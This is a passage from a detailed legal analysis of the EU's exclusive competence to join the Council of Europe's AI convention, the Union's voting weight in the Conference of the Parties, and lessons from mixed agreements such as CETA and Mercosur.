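The early drafts covered both public and private actors. They used the terms "AI provider" and "AI user" and gave "AI subjects" specific rights, such as human review of decisions. A new draft in July 2023 dropped all of this. Stoyanova traced the change through the published drafts but could not establish which governments had asked for it, because the Council of Europe keeps negotiating positions confidential. When she asked in 2025, the committee's secretariat confirmed that the preparatory papers were not public.

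Hoxtell's interviews give a partial account of the negotiations. The United States could accept binding rules on the government's own use of AI and on its contractors, but not on companies in general. Congress was still debating its approach, and the Biden administration could act only within existing law. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom supported the US. The Commission wanted the convention to cover companies by default and let governments opt out, which was the model closest to the AI Act. The Union could bargain normally on this subject because it had both the power to act and a law of its own, but it still lost most of the argument.

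The final text requires every party to address the risks from private companies' AI but lets it choose how. A party can apply the convention's principles and obligations to companies or take "other appropriate measures", and it must declare its choice, as the Commission had insisted. Hoxtell describes this as an opt-in and counts the private sector among the treaty's exemptions. Stoyanova, whose reading is closer to the text, argues that the duty to address the risks binds every party and that the two options are hard to tell apart. The duty is still weak, because parties can meet it with voluntary measures, according to the convention's explanatory report.

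The Union chose to apply the convention's principles and obligations in full, as did Norway. In a declaration attached to its ratification decision, the Council of the EU undertook to apply them, through the AI Act, to companies that sell or use AI systems in the Union. The declaration also strengthened the Union's claim to exclusive competence, because most of the Act's duties fall on companies, and a convention limited to governments would have overlapped with the Act much less.

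### The dispute of summer 2024

The Committee of Ministers adopted the text on 17 May 2024 and set the signing ceremony for 5 September in Vilnius. On 26 June the Commission proposed that the Union sign alone. Its *Proposal for a Council Decision on the signing* (2024) argued that the convention's scope "coincides" with that of the AI Act, even in its exemptions for research, defence and national security. The brief draft decision did not mention the member states' responsibility for national security or give them any role in the convention's later work.

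Twelve days later the talks were deadlocked. In *EU's signature of world's first AI treaty faces delay amid deadlock*, Bertuzzi (2024) reported that there was a clash over who had the competence to sign and that most governments did not expect the Union to be ready by September.

The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on the signing, on behalf of the European Union* (2024), the text that went to a vote, reached the Commission's conclusion more cautiously. It described the convention and the AI Act as coinciding only "to a large extent", and cited other EU laws on data protection, discrimination, online platforms, political advertising and product liability to cover the rest. New recitals (the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law) added the conditions already mentioned: the Commission would not speak on national security, its delegation would include national representatives,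 and competence would be assessed afresh for every future agreement. The governments appear to have let the Union sign this treaty alone in exchange for a say in how the Commission would act under it and a promise that the decision would not determine later cases.

The Council voted by written procedure, without a meeting. When voting closed on 28 August, 24 governments had voted in favour and three had abstained, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2024). The Council did not name the three. It published statements by Portugal, France and the Commission, but these do not identify the abstainers, because a government can file a critical statement and still vote in favour.

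Portugal was the only one of the three to reject the legal reasoning. It argued that the convention concerned shared competences outside Article 3(2), particularly on matters that the AI Act excludes. It also noted that the security exemption "is not total", because exempt activities must still respect international law. Portugal still promised to respect the convention and to interpret it in light of EU law.

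In its statement, France raised concerns about influence but did not dispute exclusive competence. It wanted the Union to have 27 votes in the Conference of the Parties or, failing that, member states to join the convention alongside it. If neither happened, France would examine "all appropriate steps". It also insisted that the Commission faithfully reflect positions adopted by the Council.

The Commission promised to seek the 27 votes but would not commit to proposing national accession if it failed to get them. It reserved its right to decide which proposals to make.

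### Who arranges the signature

The Commission also objected to the sentence in Article 2 of the decision stating that "the Commission shall ensure the signing of the Convention". The Commission wanted that result, but it denied that the Council had the authority to grant it, citing the judgment of 9 April 2024 in *Commission v Council*, case C-551/21.

That case arose from a fisheries agreement with Gabon. The Council had authorised the signature and let its presidency, which rotates among the member states, choose who would sign. Tomazini de Souza (2024), in *Who You Gonna Call?*, notes that the usual signatory had been the ambassador of the country holding the presidency. The Court of Justice held that deciding whether the Union signs is a policy choice for the Council, while signing the document is a way of representing the Union abroad, which Article 17 TEU entrusts to the Commission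 except in foreign and security policy.

Partners can therefore expect the Commission to arrange the signature of an ordinary AI treaty once the Council has approved it. Commission vice-president Věra Jourová represented the Union in Vilnius, according to the EEAS, the Union's diplomatic service. The judgment does not affect whether member states also sign, and it would not cover an agreement on military AI under the common foreign and security policy.

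### From signature to ratification

The Commission proposed ratification on 3 June 2025. On 28 July, all 27 governments agreed to ask the Parliament for its consent (Council of the European Union, *End of written procedure*, 2025). Italy voted in favour but added a statement giving two reasons to see the competence as "concurrent", meaning shared: national security remains with the states, and the AI Act needs national legislation before it can work fully. Like France, it also demanded the 27 votes or a right for the states to join.

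The European Parliament did not reopen the question of competence. Its two lead committees approved the convention in January 2026 by 77 votes to 19, with eight abstentions. Their *Recommendation on the draft Council decision on the conclusion* (2026) treats the convention as an international baseline that EU law already exceeds. The full Parliament consented in March, and by mid-May the Council had adopted its final decision and the EU had ratified the convention.

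Accounts of these events often get the parties wrong. The digital governance project CADE wrote in *European Union ratifies Council of Europe AI convention* that individual member states were parties alongside the Union. The *European Union* entry in Digital Policy Alert's database of technology rules lists all 27 states among the implementers of the signing. This is defensible as a description of who must apply the rules, but readers could easily mistake it for a list of signatories. Even in a careful study, Hoxtell describes the Union as signing "on behalf of its 27 member states" and expects EU members to be the largest bloc of early ratifiers.

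The Union is one party to the convention, and none of its 27 member states is a party in its own right. This affects when the convention takes effect, because it needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, as the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the conclusion* (2025) explains. The Union counts as one of the five but not as one of the three, because it is not a member of the Council of Europe. Those three must come from the 19 members outside the EU, such as Norway, Ukraine or the United Kingdom.

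### Was the Union's competence really exclusive?

The wording of the claim changed within eight weeks in the summer of 2024, before the EU signed the convention. The Commission's first proposal, in June, used "coincides". By 20 August the Council had changed this to "coincide to a large extent", and the final decision in 2026 repeated the Council's phrase.

The Council's softer wording is the better legal argument because it repeats the Court of Justice's test, which does not require an exact match. A single convention clause that went beyond the AI Act would disprove the June wording, and such clauses exist. For example, the convention covers some testing of unreleased systems if the testing could interfere with human rights, while the AI Act does not regulate most testing before release. The Council's wording allows for a gap of that size.

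Applied to this convention, the Court's point-by-point comparison would look roughly like this:

| What the convention covers | EU rules on the same subject | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | AI Act | Close |
| Privacy and personal data | General Data Protection Regulation | Close |
| Considering bans on some uses | The AI Act's list of prohibited practices | Close |
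| Assessing risks to rights and democracy | AI Act, mainly for high-risk systems | Partial |
| Equality | Directives against discrimination, which states may exceed | Partial |
| Complaints and remedies | AI Act and data protection law, alongside national court systems | Partial |
| Digital skills for the whole population | Some EU rules and programmes; education policy stays with the states | Weak |
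| Conduct of exempt security activities | None | None |

The Union does not need to rely on the AI Act alone. The Council also lists other laws, following the Court's approach in the broadcasting case, where it considered several directives together.

The convention's structure gives the Union another argument. Each party must declare how it will treat private companies. If the states had joined separately, Hungary might have chosen "other appropriate measures" while Sweden applied the convention's principles in full, although the AI Act sets the same rules for companies in both countries. Article 27 also requires parties that belong to the EU to apply EU rules among themselves. The drafters evidently thought that individual EU states might join, but Article 27 gives little support to the states' case because it is a disconnection clause, like the one in the new Lugano Convention.

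The states' best general argument is that the two texts serve different purposes. The AI Act mainly regulates products and services on a market, whereas the convention concerns how those exercising public power treat people. If a city used AI to decide which streets to clean first and neglected poor districts, that could engage the convention's principle of equality, yet the system would probably face few duties under the Act. A government could therefore argue that its commitment covered a matter that EU law barely regulated. The Union replies that legislators deliberately kept the burden on low-risk systems light, and that a treaty adding duties to those systems alters the scope of that choice, much as in the broadcasting case.

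Another argument for the states' treaty power is that the convention sets minimum standards, since Article 22 lets parties give wider protection. In the 1993 chemicals case, the states kept treaty power because both the international convention and the Community rules set minimum standards. Here, only the convention consists mostly of minimum standards. The AI Act is largely full harmonisation, so a state cannot simply add stricter rules of its own to satisfy both texts.

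Italy's point about national legislation is weaker still. National authorities carry out most EU law, including in fields where the EU undoubtedly has exclusive competence. For example, Italian officers collect customs duties even though Italy cannot negotiate tariffs.

The last and most serious objection is Portugal's, about security. If the "understanding" in Article 3 is a binding condition, the convention does regulate how intelligence agencies use AI, though only lightly, and the Union cannot commit the member states to that. The Community and its member states had to act jointly on the chemicals convention because the Community could not claim exclusive competence over all of it.

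The understanding probably did not require the member states to join, because it refers to international law that already applies. All 27 states are parties to the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds their security services with or without an AI treaty. The states have nothing to conclude when a clause creates no new obligation, and an incidental clause does not normally change who signs.

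This answer has a drawback for Europe's partners. When Norway or the United Kingdom ratifies, it accepts the understanding for its own intelligence agencies. The Union has no intelligence agencies to accept it for, and France and Germany have not joined, so neither has accepted it as a party to this convention. Both still have human rights obligations, but a partner that wanted a specific assurance about AI in French intelligence work would have to ask the French government.

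Under existing case law, the Court of Justice would probably have upheld the Union's claim, though the public-sector argument makes this less certain than one might infer from the 24 votes in favour. The Council settled the matter by voting, so the Court has not ruled on it. An amendment could revive the dispute, because the Council's decision requires a new assessment of competence for any change to the convention. If the parties later replaced the understanding with real duties for security agencies, Portugal's argument would be very hard to answer.

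## How much say will the EU have in running the AI convention?

The EU ratified the AI convention in May 2026, but it is not yet in force. Once the convention has five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members, it takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. On 23 October 2026 the Dutch government's treaty database listed 21 signatories and one ratification, the EU's. Even if four countries had ratified the next day, the convention could not have taken effect before 1 February 2027.

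The United Kingdom and Norway have signed the convention but not ratified it, and France has not signed it. Some websites report otherwise. In August 2025, Werner updated *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (2024) to say that the convention had enough ratifications, including from these three countries, and would enter into force that November.

### Three ratifications from nineteen countries

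The EU made the threshold harder to reach by joining without its member states, because only the 19 Council of Europe members outside the EU can now supply the three ratifications. Fifteen of them have signed, but Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye have not. If the EU states had been joining too, any three of the 46 members would have been enough.

The fifth ratification can come from any other signatory, including the five outside the Council of Europe: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. The Council of Europe's *Draft Meeting Report* (2026) records that, at a meeting in April, Moldova, Canada and Israel described efforts to speed up ratification. Of those, only Moldova would count towards the three Council of Europe members required. In *Anchoring Global AI Governance*, Hoxtell (2025) expected the convention to reach its threshold, but thought it highly unlikely that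 the United States would ratify under the Trump administration.

An ordinary committee looks after the convention until the Conference of the Parties is set up, according to the Council of Europe's *Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies (CDNET)*. EU governments are well placed on the committee, since its chair is Spanish and officials from EU states hold six of the nine places on its bureau. Only parties have seats in the conference, so Spain, Italy and the Netherlands will then have to work through the Union's delegation.

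### What the Conference of the Parties can decide

The conference will discuss how well the convention is working, exchange information, help settle disputes and give its opinion on amendments. It can also recommend how to interpret the convention. These recommendations are not binding, but according to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024), parties are expected to take them into account in good faith. They could matter a good deal because the convention's duties are loose. For example, a party must ensure "adequate" transparency, and an agreed interpretation of "adequate" would largely determine what that duty requires.

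The conference must adopt its own rules of procedure by consensus within twelve months of the convention's entry into force. The Explanatory Report defines consensus as the absence of sustained objection, without a formal vote. The convention's text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), specifies no consequence for missing the deadline. It also does not settle how many votes each party has or what majority a decision needs. The first few parties will decide both, which is why Hoxtell advised the EU to ratify early.

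The EU can block amendments to the convention however many votes it has, because an amendment takes effect only when every party has accepted it. It can also block a country that did not help draft the convention, such as China, from joining, because such a country needs an invitation and every party must consent to it. Amendments and invitations also need the approval of the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers. The EU is not a member of the Committee, but its member states hold 27 of the 46 seats.

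The number of votes the EU has would matter mainly for recommendations on interpretation and for practical decisions such as the format of the parties' reports, and only if the rules of procedure allowed majority decisions. If the conference decided everything by consensus, any one party could block a proposal, even if the EU had 27 votes.

### One vote or twenty-seven

In its ratification decision, the Council of the EU set a goal of 27 votes, one for each member state. Having 27 votes would make a large difference, as a count of three possible memberships shows.

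| Who has joined | If the EU has one vote | If the EU has 27 votes |
|---|---|---|
| The EU and four other parties, the minimum for entry into force | 1 of 5 (20%) | 27 of 31 (87%) |
| All 21 present signatories | 1 of 21 (5%) | 27 of 47 (57%) |
| The EU and all 30 non-EU states entitled to sign without an invitation | 1 of 31 (3%) | 27 of 57 (47%) |

If the parties were the present signatories, the EU's 27 votes would be enough to pass any decision that required a simple majority. If the rules required two-thirds, the EU would need five more votes to pass a decision but could block one on its own. It would lose its simple majority once 27 non-EU countries had joined.

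Other governments could reasonably object that giving one party most of the votes is hard to reconcile with the "equal participation of all Parties" in decisions that the Explanatory Report promises. Norway or the United Kingdom could also point out that the Union chose to be a single party. The EU would have 27 votes but owe only one report on how it applies the convention, whereas 27 separate parties would owe one each.

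The EU argues that its voting weight should reflect the 27 countries its ratification binds. Under a one-party, one-vote rule, it would have no more votes than San Marino. If the member states had joined, the other parties would probably have faced a bloc of 27 votes, since the duty of sincere cooperation would have made the member states vote together. On this view, the Union's request would produce the same balance of votes as a mixed agreement.

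Existing treaties give the EU only partial support. The 1992 UN climate convention gives a regional organisation as many votes as it has member states that are parties, but the organisation may not vote if any of them does. The agreement that set up the World Trade Organization likewise gives the Union one vote for each of its member states that belongs to the organisation. In both cases the Union casts votes for countries that have joined. The North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission is a closer parallel, because fisheries conservation is an exclusive EU competence and the Union represents its members there. The Union has one vote in the commission, as Norway and Iceland do.

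The Council of Europe's secretariat proposed the usual formula for the AI convention. A clause in the December 2023 draft, in square brackets because the negotiators had not agreed on it, gave the EU as many votes as it has member states "which are Contracting Parties". The clause evidently assumed a mixed agreement. Read literally, it would give the Union no votes today, because none of its member states is a party. The negotiators left the clause out of the final text, so the Union must now ask for a more generous formula.

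### If the other parties refuse

The Council's decision also says that if the Union cannot obtain 27 votes, the Commission should propose that the Union empower the member states to join alongside it. Article 2(1) TFEU permits this even where the Union's competence is exclusive, so France, for example, could become a party without anyone conceding that the competence was shared.

This fallback strengthens the Union's position in the talks on the rules of procedure. Every member state of the Council of Europe can sign the convention, so no other party could stop the EU's 27 members from joining. Under the usual formula they would then have 27 votes, cast either by the Union or by the states themselves. A government that refused the EU's request might therefore only delay the same result, though the delay could be long because all 27 would have to ratify. Some partners might even prefer that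 outcome, since each of the 27 would then have to write its own report.

The threat's credibility depends on the Commission's willingness to carry it out. The Council of the European Union put the fallback in a recital, which does not create a free-standing duty, and worded it with "should". France and Italy expect the Commission to make the proposal, but in the statement the Council published with the 2024 vote, the Commission promised only to "consider other appropriate courses of action" and reserved its right of initiative.

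That right gives the Commission a strong position. Under Article 241 TFEU the Council can ask it for a proposal by simple majority, but the Commission may decline if it gives its reasons. Governments that signed without the EU's authorisation would risk a case before the Court of Justice and reopen the dispute over exclusive competence. The EU has authorised its states to act for it before, for instance under the convention on child abduction, which the Union could not join itself. Under the AI convention, it would be using the same power to gain votes in a body where it already had a seat.

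The Commission also has an institutional reason to hesitate, since 27 national accessions would make it one of 28 European voices. It might settle for a compromise, such as fewer than 27 votes or a rule that the conference always decides by consensus. Whether France and Italy would accept that is unclear. In its 2025 statement, which the Council of the European Union attached to the record of that vote, Italy measures success by whether the Union's votes reflect "its weight in the Council of Europe". A consensus rule would not give any party that kind of weight.

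### Speaking for the Union in Strasbourg

Article 218(9) TFEU sets out how the EU reaches a position in a treaty body that is about to adopt an act with legal effects. The Commission proposes the position, the Council adopts it, normally by qualified majority, and the Commission presents it to the other parties. The European Parliament has no vote. The Council's decision lists the rules of procedure as one act that will need this process, so the ministers will decide in advance what the Commission may accept on the 27 votes.

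It is less clear whether the procedure covers the conference's recommendations, which are not binding. In *Germany v Council* (C-399/12), a 2014 case about international wine standards, the Court of Justice held that non-binding recommendations can have legal effects if EU legislation incorporates them. The AI Act has no clause that adopts the conference's recommendations, so the argument for applying Article 218(9) would be weaker than in the wine case. The Council avoided the problem by stating that it should be involved in forming any position "whatever its nature". It based this partly on Article 16(1) TEU, which gives it policy-making and coordinating functions.

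In its 2024 statement, France asked that governments have enough time to negotiate each position and that the Commission keep them fully informed of what happens in the conference. If the Commission agrees, the other parties will often meet an EU delegation that has already settled its position in Brussels and cannot move far from it during a meeting. This could be awkward in a body that works by consensus, where delegates often compromise by redrafting a sentence on the spot. But a position that most governments have approved in advance is less likely to be reversed afterwards.

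The Union's delegation will include one official from each member state, who can follow the discussion and advise but will not vote for their own country. This gives smaller states the same presence as Germany, but every member state will have less than it does in the Committee of Ministers, where each speaks for itself.

The Union's delegation will be weakest on national security, because the Council has told the Commission not to discuss it. Suppose Norway proposed a recommendation on what counts as a "national security interest" under Article 3 of the convention, which would affect how many surveillance systems the exemption covers. The Commission could not take part, so the Union might be unable to cast its 27 votes, and no EU government would be there as a party to speak instead. The remaining parties could adopt an interpretation without hearing Europe's view.

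The boundary will also be hard to draw in practice. Police forces use AI to look for terrorists, and a face recognition system at an airport may serve both border control and an intelligence agency. The Commission would have to decide, perhaps during a meeting, whether a question about such a system concerned security or ordinary policing, on which the AI Act does set rules. National officials in the delegation would probably have their own views on that decision.

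### Reports and national oversight bodies

The convention has few means of checking whether a party keeps its promises. Each party must report to the conference within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on what it has done about the use of AI by public authorities and about the risks from private companies. The report need not cover the exempt security activities. Even on the fastest timetable still possible after October 2026, the EU's first report would not be due until early 2029.

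The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2025)265* (2025) says the Commission will ensure monitoring and implementation at Union level. The Commission will therefore presumably write a single report on the conduct of public authorities in 27 countries. It will have to get much of the information from national governments, because it does not run their police forces or welfare offices. A partner interested in how Hungary uses AI to allocate benefits may find only a sentence on it, or nothing. The conference can still prevent this, because it decides the format of the reports.

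Each party must have an independent domestic body to oversee compliance, with enough powers, expertise and resources to do its work. The Explanatory Report accepts a broad range of arrangements, including an existing regulator or even an overseer within a government body that supervises the development and use of AI, provided that the overseer has sufficient distance from those it oversees. Each party chooses its own overseer, and the convention has no procedure for testing whether that body is independent enough.

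No outside body has the right to inspect a ministry, demand a company's records or test an AI system. Hoxtell notes that the convention lacks a clearly defined compliance mechanism, such as independent monitoring, and leaves the conference to design one. If two parties disagree about what the convention requires, they must negotiate or choose some other peaceful means. They can take the dispute to the conference if both agree, but it can only advise them, and neither can force the other to go to court.

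Supporters of the convention expect these checks to improve with use. Ævarsdóttir, who drafted a committee's opinion on the text for the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, put her hopes in the reporting duty, peer pressure and a "dynamic interpretation" by the conference. But governments cannot press each other over reports that are vague or secret. Hoxtell therefore recommends that the conference publish the reports along with its own assessments, and that it introduce a review of how each country applies the convention. He also sees a risk that strict reviews would put off governments still deciding whether to join.

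The conference will cover both the reviews and the EU's votes in one set of rules, and any party can delay their adoption. Norway or the United Kingdom could therefore offer to accept 27 votes for the EU if it agreed to report separately on each member state.

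## What happens when every member state must ratify as well?

On 30 October 2016 Canada signed two agreements with the EU and its then 28 member states. The Comprehensive Economic and Trade Agreement (CETA) removed most tariffs, and the Strategic Partnership Agreement covered political cooperation. Both are mixed agreements, so every member state has to ratify them. By August 2026, France, Ireland and Italy had ratified neither. The Union, acting alone, ratified the AI convention in twenty months.

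### Wallonia and the Canada agreement

The Commission believed it could conclude CETA without the member states. It still proposed a mixed agreement in July 2016 because several governments asked for one, as the law firm McGuireWoods notes in *CJEU Opinion on EU-Singapore FTA May Impact Approach to Future Trade Agreements*. The Commission did not wait for the Court of Justice to rule in a pending case about a similar agreement with Singapore.

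In Belgium, the federal government needs the consent of the regions before it can sign a treaty that affects their powers. On 14 October 2016 the parliament of Wallonia, the mainly French-speaking south, told the regional government to refuse consent. Wallonia has about 3.6 million people, less than 1% of the EU's population. Its politicians objected above all to a tribunal in which foreign investors could sue governments without going through national courts. The other 27 governments were ready to sign, but Canada's prime minister had to cancel his trip to the signing ceremony.

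The Belgian governments reached a deal on 27 October. The EU and Canada added a joint text on how to interpret CETA, which confirmed that governments could still regulate in the public interest. The Council also entered 38 statements in its minutes. In one of them, Belgium promised to ask the Court of Justice whether the tribunal was compatible with EU law, and Wallonia declared that it did not intend to ratify CETA with the tribunal as it stood. The text of CETA did not change, and the parties signed it three days late.

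The Court approved the tribunal in April 2019. Several governments had been waiting for its ruling before ratifying, according to Agence Europe, a Brussels news service. But Belgium's Walloon parliament took another seven years, approving CETA in June 2026 under a different majority, as the Belgian broadcaster BRF reported in *Wallonisches Regionalparlament gibt Ceta grünes Licht*. The Socialists, who had led the refusal in 2016, voted against it again.

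At the end of November 2026, nine member states had still not ratified the EU's trade agreement with Canada: Belgium, Bulgaria, Cyprus, France, Greece, Hungary, Ireland, Italy and Poland. Hungary's new government had just sent it to parliament and Ireland was close to finishing, according to The Canadian Press' *Hungary's new government tables legislation to ratify EU trade deal with Canada* (2026). Ireland's delay was partly constitutional, because its Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that the country had to amend its Arbitration Act before parliament could ratify, as Carleton University explains in its guide to the national debates.

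### The part that already applies

The Council can apply an agreement provisionally between signing and conclusion. It decides by qualified majority, and national parliaments have no vote. Canadian exporters have therefore had most of the benefits of the EU's trade agreement with Canada (CETA) since 21 September 2017. Greece charges the same reduced tariffs on Canadian goods as Sweden, although Sweden has ratified the agreement and Greece has not.

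Provisional application normally covers only subjects on which the Union has the power to act. *Ratifying the Canada–European Union Comprehensive Economic and Trade Agreement* (HillNotes, 2025), from the Canadian parliament's research service, reports that some of the agreement's rules on investment, financial services and intellectual property do not yet apply. These include the investor tribunal, which caused most of the trouble.

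An AI treaty would run into the same problem. If it combined rules on labelling AI-generated content with limits on intelligence agencies, the Council could apply the labelling rules at once, because the Union could have agreed to them alone. The limits would have to wait for the national parliaments, so partners such as Canada or Japan would not get them for years.

Provisional application is also easier to end than a treaty in force. Either side can stop applying CETA by written notice, which takes effect within about two months. Crina Viju-Miljusevic, a professor at Carleton University, told the Canadian Senate in November 2026 that incomplete ratification creates risk for large investments, particularly in critical minerals, where projects take a lot of capital and many years. Anyone building an inspection service for an AI treaty would have a similar worry.

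### If one country refuses for good

Dutch voters came closest to stopping a mixed agreement outright. The EU and its members finished signing an association agreement with Ukraine in June 2014. Five states had ratified it by mid-September, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Slovak parliament ratifies EU-Ukraine Association Agreement*, and by early 2016 only the Netherlands had not. In an advisory referendum that April, about 61% of voters rejected the agreement. Turnout was 32%, just above the 30% needed for a valid result.

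The Dutch government asked the other EU leaders for assurances before deciding whether to ratify or withdraw. In December 2016 all 28 leaders adopted a decision declaring that the agreement did not make Ukraine a candidate for membership, give it a security guarantee or oblige the member states to provide military aid. The Dutch parliament then approved the agreement, which took full effect in September 2017. Ukraine had negotiated the text, but the EU leaders settled its interpretation among themselves. A country that signs a mixed AI treaty with the EU should expect something similar, and might want a say in any such declaration.

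Under a 2016 Council statement, provisional application of CETA will end if a member state's ratification fails "permanently and definitively" and its government formally notifies the others. The Cypriot parliament voted against CETA in 2020, and the French Senate did so in 2024. Neither government has sent a notification, so the agreement still applies in both countries.

The statement leaves the decision with governments that mostly want the agreement to continue. This protects the partner from a single hostile vote, but a parliament can also say no without legal effect, which is odd for a procedure meant to secure national consent. If a government did send the notification, the parties could add assurances, redraft the agreement without that country or drop the contested clause. Otherwise the agreement would lapse for every party, including the states that had ratified.

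### Two exceptions in the Singapore agreement

The Commission had asked the Court in July 2015 whether the Union could conclude the Singapore trade agreement alone. The European Parliament supported the Commission's view that it could, while the Council and 25 member states wanted a mixed agreement, as *Opinion 2/15 of the CJEU* (2018) recounts. The Court answered in May 2017, in *Opinion Free Trade Agreement EU and Singapore* (2017), also known as Opinion 2/15. It found that almost the whole agreement fell within the Union's exclusive competence, mostly as trade policy, and made two exceptions:

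- **Non-direct investment.** Someone who buys a few shares in a company, with no say in how it is run, is making a non-direct investment. The Union's trade powers cover only direct investment. The Commission argued that the treaty rules on free movement of capital were "common rules" that such an agreement could affect, but the Court held that the phrase means legislation, not the founding treaties. Competence was therefore shared.
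- **Disputes between investors and states.** A tribunal for these disputes takes cases away from national courts, so the Court held that the Union could not set one up without the states' consent.

The second exception would apply equally to an AI treaty that let foreign developers sue European governments before an international tribunal.

The Singapore agreement commits both sides to respect certain international labour and environmental standards and not to weaken their own protections in order to attract trade. The Court classed these commitments as trade policy because they attached conditions to trade and did not set the level of protection. The Union could therefore probably make a trade agreement alone that includes a promise not to relax AI safety laws to win investment.

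Segura Serrano (2017) criticises the Court for having "chosen to impose" mixity through a conservative view of trade powers. The criticism is fair on investment, but the opinion helped the Commission by showing exactly what to leave out of agreements the Union would conclude alone. The Commission split the Singapore text into a trade agreement, which the Union concluded alone and which took effect in November 2019, and an investment agreement for the member states to ratify as well. It did the same with Vietnam, and left investment protection out of its agreements with Japan and New Zealand.

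Japan signed two agreements with the EU on the same day, 17 July 2018: an EU-only trade agreement and a mixed partnership agreement on political cooperation. The trade agreement took effect after six and a half months, and the partnership agreement after almost six and a half years.

### Mercosur: the same trade rules in two treaties

In its agreement with Mercosur, a South American trade bloc, the EU went further and put the same trade rules into two treaties. The partnership agreement is mixed and also covers political cooperation. The interim trade agreement is EU-only and essentially repeats the trade part of the partnership agreement, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Vice-President of the Court of Justice dismisses Poland’s application* (2026). The interim agreement will lapse when the partnership agreement enters into force, so a national parliament that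 rejected the partnership agreement would not stop the trade rules and might prolong the interim version.

The Council approved the signing in January 2026 against the votes of France, Poland, Austria, Ireland and Hungary, which could not form a blocking minority. Provisional application began on 1 May. Any one of the five could have held up a mixed agreement for years. Instead, Poland asked the Court on 10 May to annul the Council's decision, alleging an abuse of powers and a breach of sincere cooperation. In September the Court's vice-president refused to suspend the agreement in the meantime because Poland had not shown that serious and irreparable damage was likely. The vice-president therefore did not need to decide whether the split was lawful.

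The European Parliament also voted 334 to 324 to ask the Court for an opinion. The opinion may not come until early 2028, according to MercoPress' *EU-Mercosur deal, six months on* (2026). Meanwhile, companies in Brazil and Spain are trading under rules the Court could still find incompatible with the EU treaties.

Splitting an AI agreement into one treaty on labelling and another on intelligence would be legally safer, because the two would not overlap. Poland's complaint is strong largely because the same rules appear in two agreements, which lets the Union apply by majority the rules that national parliaments are supposed to be considering. The Court has not yet decided whether that is an abuse.

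### Source code in digital trade agreements

The EU has begun to conclude separate agreements on digital trade, covering subjects such as data flows, electronic contracts and online consumer protection. It finished negotiating one with South Korea in March 2025 and signed another with Singapore that May. Talks with Canada opened in March 2026, according to Table.Media's *Canada* (2026). The Singapore agreement is EU-only, as expected after Opinion 2/15, because rules on market access for digital products are trade policy.

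These agreements set no safety duties for AI developers. Their most relevant provision concerns source code, the human-readable instructions from which software is built. The Singapore agreement bars either side from demanding a company's source code as a condition of selling its software. Unless it has exceptions, such a ban could stop a regulator from examining an AI system before it reaches the market.

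The EU therefore insists on exceptions. Its trade agreement with New Zealand, in force since 2024, lets regulators and certification bodies inspect source code to check compliance with the law, including rules against discrimination and bias. The AI Act relies on that freedom, because it allows national authorities to demand the source code of a high-risk system if documents and tests have not been enough to judge whether the system complies. The Union could sign an EU-only trade agreement that limits its ability to check AI systems, without any national parliament voting on it, but so far it has been careful not to.

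### Does the Union have to wait for the last state?

The Union signed the Istanbul Convention, a Council of Europe treaty on violence against women and domestic violence, in June 2017. Several governments opposed it, and for a time the Council would not conclude it without a "common accord", meaning that every member state had agreed to be bound in its own areas of competence. The European Parliament asked the Court of Justice whether the Council was allowed to wait for a common accord, and whether it was obliged to.

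In Opinion 1/19 (October 2021), the Court held that the Council may wait for the member states' common accord before concluding a mixed agreement, but does not have to. The EU treaties set no deadline, so the Council can take time to seek wider support. It may not make common accord a legal condition, because a decision that needs a qualified majority would then in effect need unanimity. In June 2023 the Council concluded the Istanbul Convention for the Union, although six member states had not ratified it. The Union joined only for the parts within its exclusive competence, such as cooperation between courts in criminal cases and the treatment of asylum seekers.

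The opinion helps most with treaties open to many countries. In an AI treaty of that kind, the Union could commit itself on labelling while the national parliaments were still debating the intelligence clause. The other parties would then need to know which member states' intelligence agencies were covered, since the treaty might bind Sweden's but not Hungary's.

Allowing the Council to conclude an agreement before every member state has ratified helps much less when the agreement has a single partner. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2017) described a process for CETA in which the Council concludes the agreement only after every member state has ratified it. EU law no longer requires that order, but under CETA's own text the agreement enters fully into force only when both sides have completed their procedures, and the European side includes all the member states. Canada is waiting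 too. According to HillNotes, its government can complete ratification by an order in council once the last EU state has finished.

### What national ratification buys

Supporters of mixed agreements can point to several benefits. The Irish Supreme Court found a constitutional defect that a vote in the Council would not have revealed. Wallonia's refusal led to a ruling on whether the investor tribunal was lawful, which settled the question for later agreements. When the EU and all its member states sign, they also avoid a legal dispute beforehand over who holds which power, a question that took the Court 22 months to decide in the Singapore case.

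Supporters of national ratification argue that 28 European signatures impress other countries more than one. This argument is stronger for security than for trade, because a promise about French intelligence agencies means little without France. The same is true of their argument that a state will take more care over a treaty its own parliament has approved. The nine states that have not ratified CETA must still apply its tariffs because EU law obliges them to. In areas where EU law does not bind states in this way, such as intelligence work, a vote in the national parliament may be the only thing that commits the next government.

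An EU-only agreement also has democratic consent, since the Council votes on it and the European Parliament usually does too. It does not give each country a veto, though, and the Mercosur dispute shows how much some governments resent losing that. For an AI treaty, the sensible rule is to use mixity only for promises that the Union cannot keep by itself. Governments have often wanted mixity for other promises as well, and CETA is mixed partly for that reason.

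### How long a mixed AI treaty would take

The Dutch Treaty Database's *Comprehensive Economic and Trade Agreement (CETA)* shows that ratification times ranged from just over four months for Latvia to almost seven years for Germany. It took three years and seven months for 14 of the present 27 member states to ratify. The EU's other agreement with Canada reached 14 ratifications in a little over a year and a half, according to the database's *Strategic Partnership Agreement between the European Union and its Member States*. That agreement aroused hardly any opposition and has no investor tribunal, yet it took more than six years to reach 24 ratifications and was still at 24 in August 2026. Controversy explains why CETA started slowly, but the last few states can be slow to ratify even an uncontroversial agreement.

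| Mixed agreement | Signed | Time until every EU state had ratified and the agreement was in force |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, association | June 2014 | 3 years 2 months |
| South Korea, trade | October 2010 | 5 years 2 months |
| Japan, partnership | July 2018 | 6 years 5 months |
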